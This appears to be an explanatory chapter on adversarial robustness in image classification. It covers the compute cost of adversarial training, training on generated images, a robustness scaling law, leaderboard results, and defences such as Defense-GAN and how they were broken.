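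Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured a training step's computation in forward passes, each being the computation for one prediction. An ordinary step uses about three, one for the prediction and two for the backward pass, while their adversarial step uses 27.

| Part of the step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
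| Ten attack steps, each with a prediction and a backward pass to the pixels | 20 |
| Prediction for the original image, used by the attack | 1 |
| Predictions for the original and attacked images, used in the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The original image appears because they used TRADES, a popular loss that adds the usual loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked versions. With the simpler objective above, the total would be 23, nearly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

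Using fewer attack steps saves a lot of computation. With three steps, the simpler version takes as much computation as nine forward passes, only three times as much as ordinary training. *Generalist++* (2025) describes an experiment that used three steps instead of ten for ImageNet, and notes that the computation required still limits adversarial training on large datasets. Mądry and colleagues found that training with a single step throughout can leave a network defenceless against attacks with more steps.

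### Training images from generators

Long adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images leads to robust overfitting. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then declined as training continued.

Carmon and colleagues added real photographs, but a generative model can supply as many images as the developer wants. If the model generates images of a requested class, their labels are already known. Sven Gowal and colleagues used this approach in 2021, and Zekai Wang and colleagues improved on their results in 2023 with a better diffusion model.

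RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes such results comparable by testing every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, and one needs no gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and often found the published robust accuracy more than ten points too high.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Carmon's figures and Gowal's image count come from leaderboard notes reproduced in *Initial Query*, and Gowal's accuracy comes from CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*.

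| Work | Extra images | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 37 million | 59.5% |
| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million generated | 267 million | 66.1% |
| Zekai Wang, 2023 | 50 million generated | 267 million | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million generated | 366 million | 73.7% |

The 2023 network used half as many generated images as the 2021 network but did better, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity.

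Generated images help even though the diffusion model behind the 2023 result had itself learned from CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues compared mixtures of real and generated training images. A transformer trained only on real photographs classified 56.9% of test images correctly under a 40-step attack. The same network trained only on generated images reached 73.6%, and the best mixture, 90% of it generated, reached 73.8%.

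Training lasted for 50 million examples, equivalent to 1,000 epochs of CIFAR-10. The first network was therefore trained on each photograph about 1,000 times, and the second on each generated image about once. Generated images contain no new information about cats or ships, but they provide endless variations that the network can't memorise. The comparison probably exaggerates their benefit, because Wu and colleagues always tested the final network, and stopping early would have reduced overfitting in the network trained on photographs.

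### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. Their 238 training runs used more than 10^22 FLOP in total. For the scaling law, they trained eight convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from three kinds of generator at seven levels of quality, measured by FID (lower is better).

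They extended the loss formula for language models to include image quality:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^κ

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and κ = 0.16. L is the TRADES loss, so it reflects performance on both original and attacked images. The formula accurately predicted results for two levels of image quality excluded from the fit.

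The last term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Poorer images raise it but shrink the data term, because a network soon learns all it can from them. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs. By that conversion, unlimited images with an FID of 6.79 would give a robust accuracy of about 76%. Unlimited images from their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, would give 84%, and perfect images would give 90%.

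Training these networks takes about 7,822ND of compute, compared with 6ND for a language model. Part of the difference comes from adversarial training, which multiplies compute by nine. The rest comes from convolution, which uses each weight about 145 times per image by this count.

Bartoldson and colleagues used this law to choose better combinations of network size and data. With the same compute as the 2023 record, they trained a network that had less than a third of the parameters and beat the record by almost one percentage point. Their best network trained on 500 million examples, with one real photograph for every seven generated images. It classified 93.7% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.7% under AutoAttack.

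That run took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier might have 36.5 million parameters and train on 10 million examples, or 200 passes through the training set. The record run had 10 times the parameters, 50 times the examples and nine times the computation per example, so it took about 4,500 times as much computation. At the chip speeds and prices assumed earlier for language models, the record run would still cost only a few thousand dollars.

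Further gains quickly become unaffordable. These constants imply that halving the avoidable loss takes about 370 times as much compute, compared with about 49 times for language models, when a developer divides each compute budget optimally. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance at sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes would take about 10^30 FLOP, even with unlimited perfect training images. This is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and would cost about $2 trillion at the same price per FLOP.

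That figure is very uncertain because, near a plateau, a tiny change in the predicted limit greatly changes the compute needed. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues compared the predictions of three extrapolation methods for 10^25 FLOP, about 7,000 times the compute of the record run. For one of their best generators, the two methods that include a limit predicted losses of 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79% robust accuracy. A simple trend line without a limit predicted 0.50, or 88%. The training runs alone therefore cannot establish that accuracy stops at 90%, but a test with people gave some independent support for that limit.

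### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

The definition of a bounded attack assumes that a small change to an image does not change its true label. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high, and GPT-4 also labelled the images.

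On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people had labelled all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the plateau predicted by the scaling law.

Some attacked images showed no clear object, and others seemed to show a different object from the original, such as a dog instead of a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

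The agreement between people and the scaling law is less exact than it looks. Only three people took part, all from the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of their errors came from blurry or unusual photographs. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the 90.5% figure does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at people.

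Adversarial training makes a network rely less on the faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker has to change what people see to fool it. But robust networks do not necessarily group objects as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy in July 2026 was 75.28% on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and 62.12% on its ImageNet list, which uses a smaller ε of 4/255. The newest entries were from 2024.

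Both records came from processing existing robust networks, without further training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) measured the average of each channel, a group of units that detect the same feature at different positions. It then replaced any value close to that average with the average itself. For example, if a channel averages 2.0 and the margin is 0.1, a value of 2.06 becomes 2.0, while 2.6 stays the same. This often removes small adversarial changes but keeps strong signals. It raised Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, and the best ImageNet network from 59.56% to 62.12%.

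Some of these gains could come from making the attack harder to run rather than making the network more robust. Within the margin, changing a value has no effect on the output, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. AutoAttack's gradient-free method reduces this risk but may not remove it.

Wu and colleagues came almost as close by training a transformer on the equivalent of 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10. It was 74.97% accurate under attack and 95.8% accurate on unaltered images, where the leaderboard's top network scored about two points lower.

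The best result on ImageNet is well above the best on the leaderboard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% with a transformer of about one billion parameters, using AdvXL, a method they introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained the transformer on 1.3 billion captioned web images and used a language network to turn the captions into training targets.

AdvXL saves computation by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks. The largest network was trained on 5.12 billion examples at 84 by 84 pixels, with two attack steps each, followed by a short period with larger images and three steps. This took about 12 times as much compute as training the previous best network. Wang and colleagues estimate that full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

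Smaller experiments in the same paper show that the final stage is necessary. A transformer trained only on small images with one-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 39.3%. A short final stage raised this to 52.5%, the same as for a network trained with three-step attacks from the start.

The next table shows how AdvXL's results changed with scale. It gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, which is slightly weaker than AutoAttack.

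| Transformer | Largest image collection used | Relative compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| Large, same number of examples | 13 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| Large, longer training | 13 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| Huge, longer training | 13 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 18 | 62.2% |
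| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

Moving from the large network to the huge one gained only 0.2 points with 1.3 million images, but 2.2 points with 13 million. More varied images also helped when the number of training examples stayed the same. Data and network size therefore have to grow together, as they do for language models.

More adversarial training also makes models that answer questions about images much more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares versions of one such model, LLaVA, that had different amounts of this training. The ordinary version averaged just 1.0 on four captioning and question-answering tests under attack with ε = 4/255, and the versions with more adversarial training held up much better.

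Robust networks remain less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks, matching the design where possible. The robust networks were on average about 8 percentage points less accurate, both on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate, but using only the exact matches made little difference for these two datasets. The most robust CIFAR-10 network was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of any design.

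### More images without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, more images help far less. Among the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, the attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. When they fitted both factors together to separate the two effects, the reductions were 0.46 points for data and 12.5 for parameters. Going from the smallest image collection (1.2 million) to the largest (22 billion) corresponds to a reduction of 13 points by the first estimate and 2 by the second.

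The quality of the training images seemed to matter more than the number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks against it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web were nearly as robust. The models also differed in design and training method, so image selection may not fully explain the difference.

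The attacks changed colours or brightness at random, covered images with geometric patterns, inserted other objects, or used blurred, noisy and artistic versions. None of them used gradients or limited the size of its changes. People correctly labelled more than 93% of the images with the hardest pattern at every strength. At the highest strength, the best of the five models in that comparison got about 13% wrong.

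### Defense-GAN

A generator can also clean up an attacked image before the classifier receives it. Pouya Samangouei, Maya Kabkab and Rama Chellappa proposed this defence, Defense-GAN, in 2018. It requires a GAN trained on ordinary images and works as follows:

1. Start with a random latent vector z.
2. Use gradient descent to change z until the generated image G(z) is as close as possible to the incoming image x, by minimising ‖G(z) − x‖².
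3. Repeat from several other random starts and keep the closest match.
4. Give the classifier the generated image instead of x.

If someone adds faint speckle to a handwritten 3, the generator should be able to reproduce the 3 but not the speckle, because it has learned to make only clean digits. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the defence does not depend on any particular attack. The extra computation happens during use instead of training, because every incoming image needs its own search. A search with 200 steps from each of ten starts takes 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator.

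The search also makes the defence hard to test. An attacker using gradients has to trace the error back through every step of the search, which is slow and unreliable. If the attack does poorly, the reason may be poor gradients rather than a strong defence.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined Defense-GAN and several other defences in 2018. They found that Defense-GAN's generator could produce images that looked almost the same as a given digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect search for the generated image closest to the input would return such an image unchanged. The real search was imperfect and often altered these images enough to spoil the attack, so Athalye and his colleagues built a second attack that replaced the difficult gradient with a simple approximation. It reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

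The defence also depends on how well the generator covers ordinary images. If it can't produce an unusual but genuine 3, it will replace that 3 with something else. Buzhinsky and colleagues propose measuring this problem by latent reconstruction accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on test images after a generative model has rebuilt them.

Diffusion models now defend classifiers by purifying input images, but the underlying weakness remains. Andre Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with access to the whole system can steer the diffusion model so that the cleaned image fools the classifier.

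### Bounded training and unrestricted examples

Resistance to one kind of small change often extends to others. AdvXL trained its networks only against changes that were limited at each pixel. Its largest network also reached 70.4% accuracy against changes limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained the same way.

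It is much less clear that adversarial training helps against unrestricted examples, because its objective covers only images within ε of a training image. Song and colleagues generated digits that fooled even an adversarially trained network.

In tests by Buzhinsky and colleagues, classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more resistant to latent changes. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so it could make a network slightly easier to fool with generated images, though five classifiers per task are too few to be sure. Fooling robust classifiers required more visible changes, which could help where a person checks the images, but not where a program handles them alone.

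A developer can instead train on deceptive images from a generator, with the attack changing the generator's latent vector rather than the pixels. Buzhinsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which such examples improved a classifier's overall robustness. Each attack step must run through the generator as well as the classifier, which adds computation. A large latent change may also turn an image of a 3 into a real 8, and training on that image with the label 3 would teach the classifier a mistake.

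Even after adversarial training, a network may resist only the kinds of change it has trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues continued training ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric patterns. The network became robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to colours it had not seen in training.
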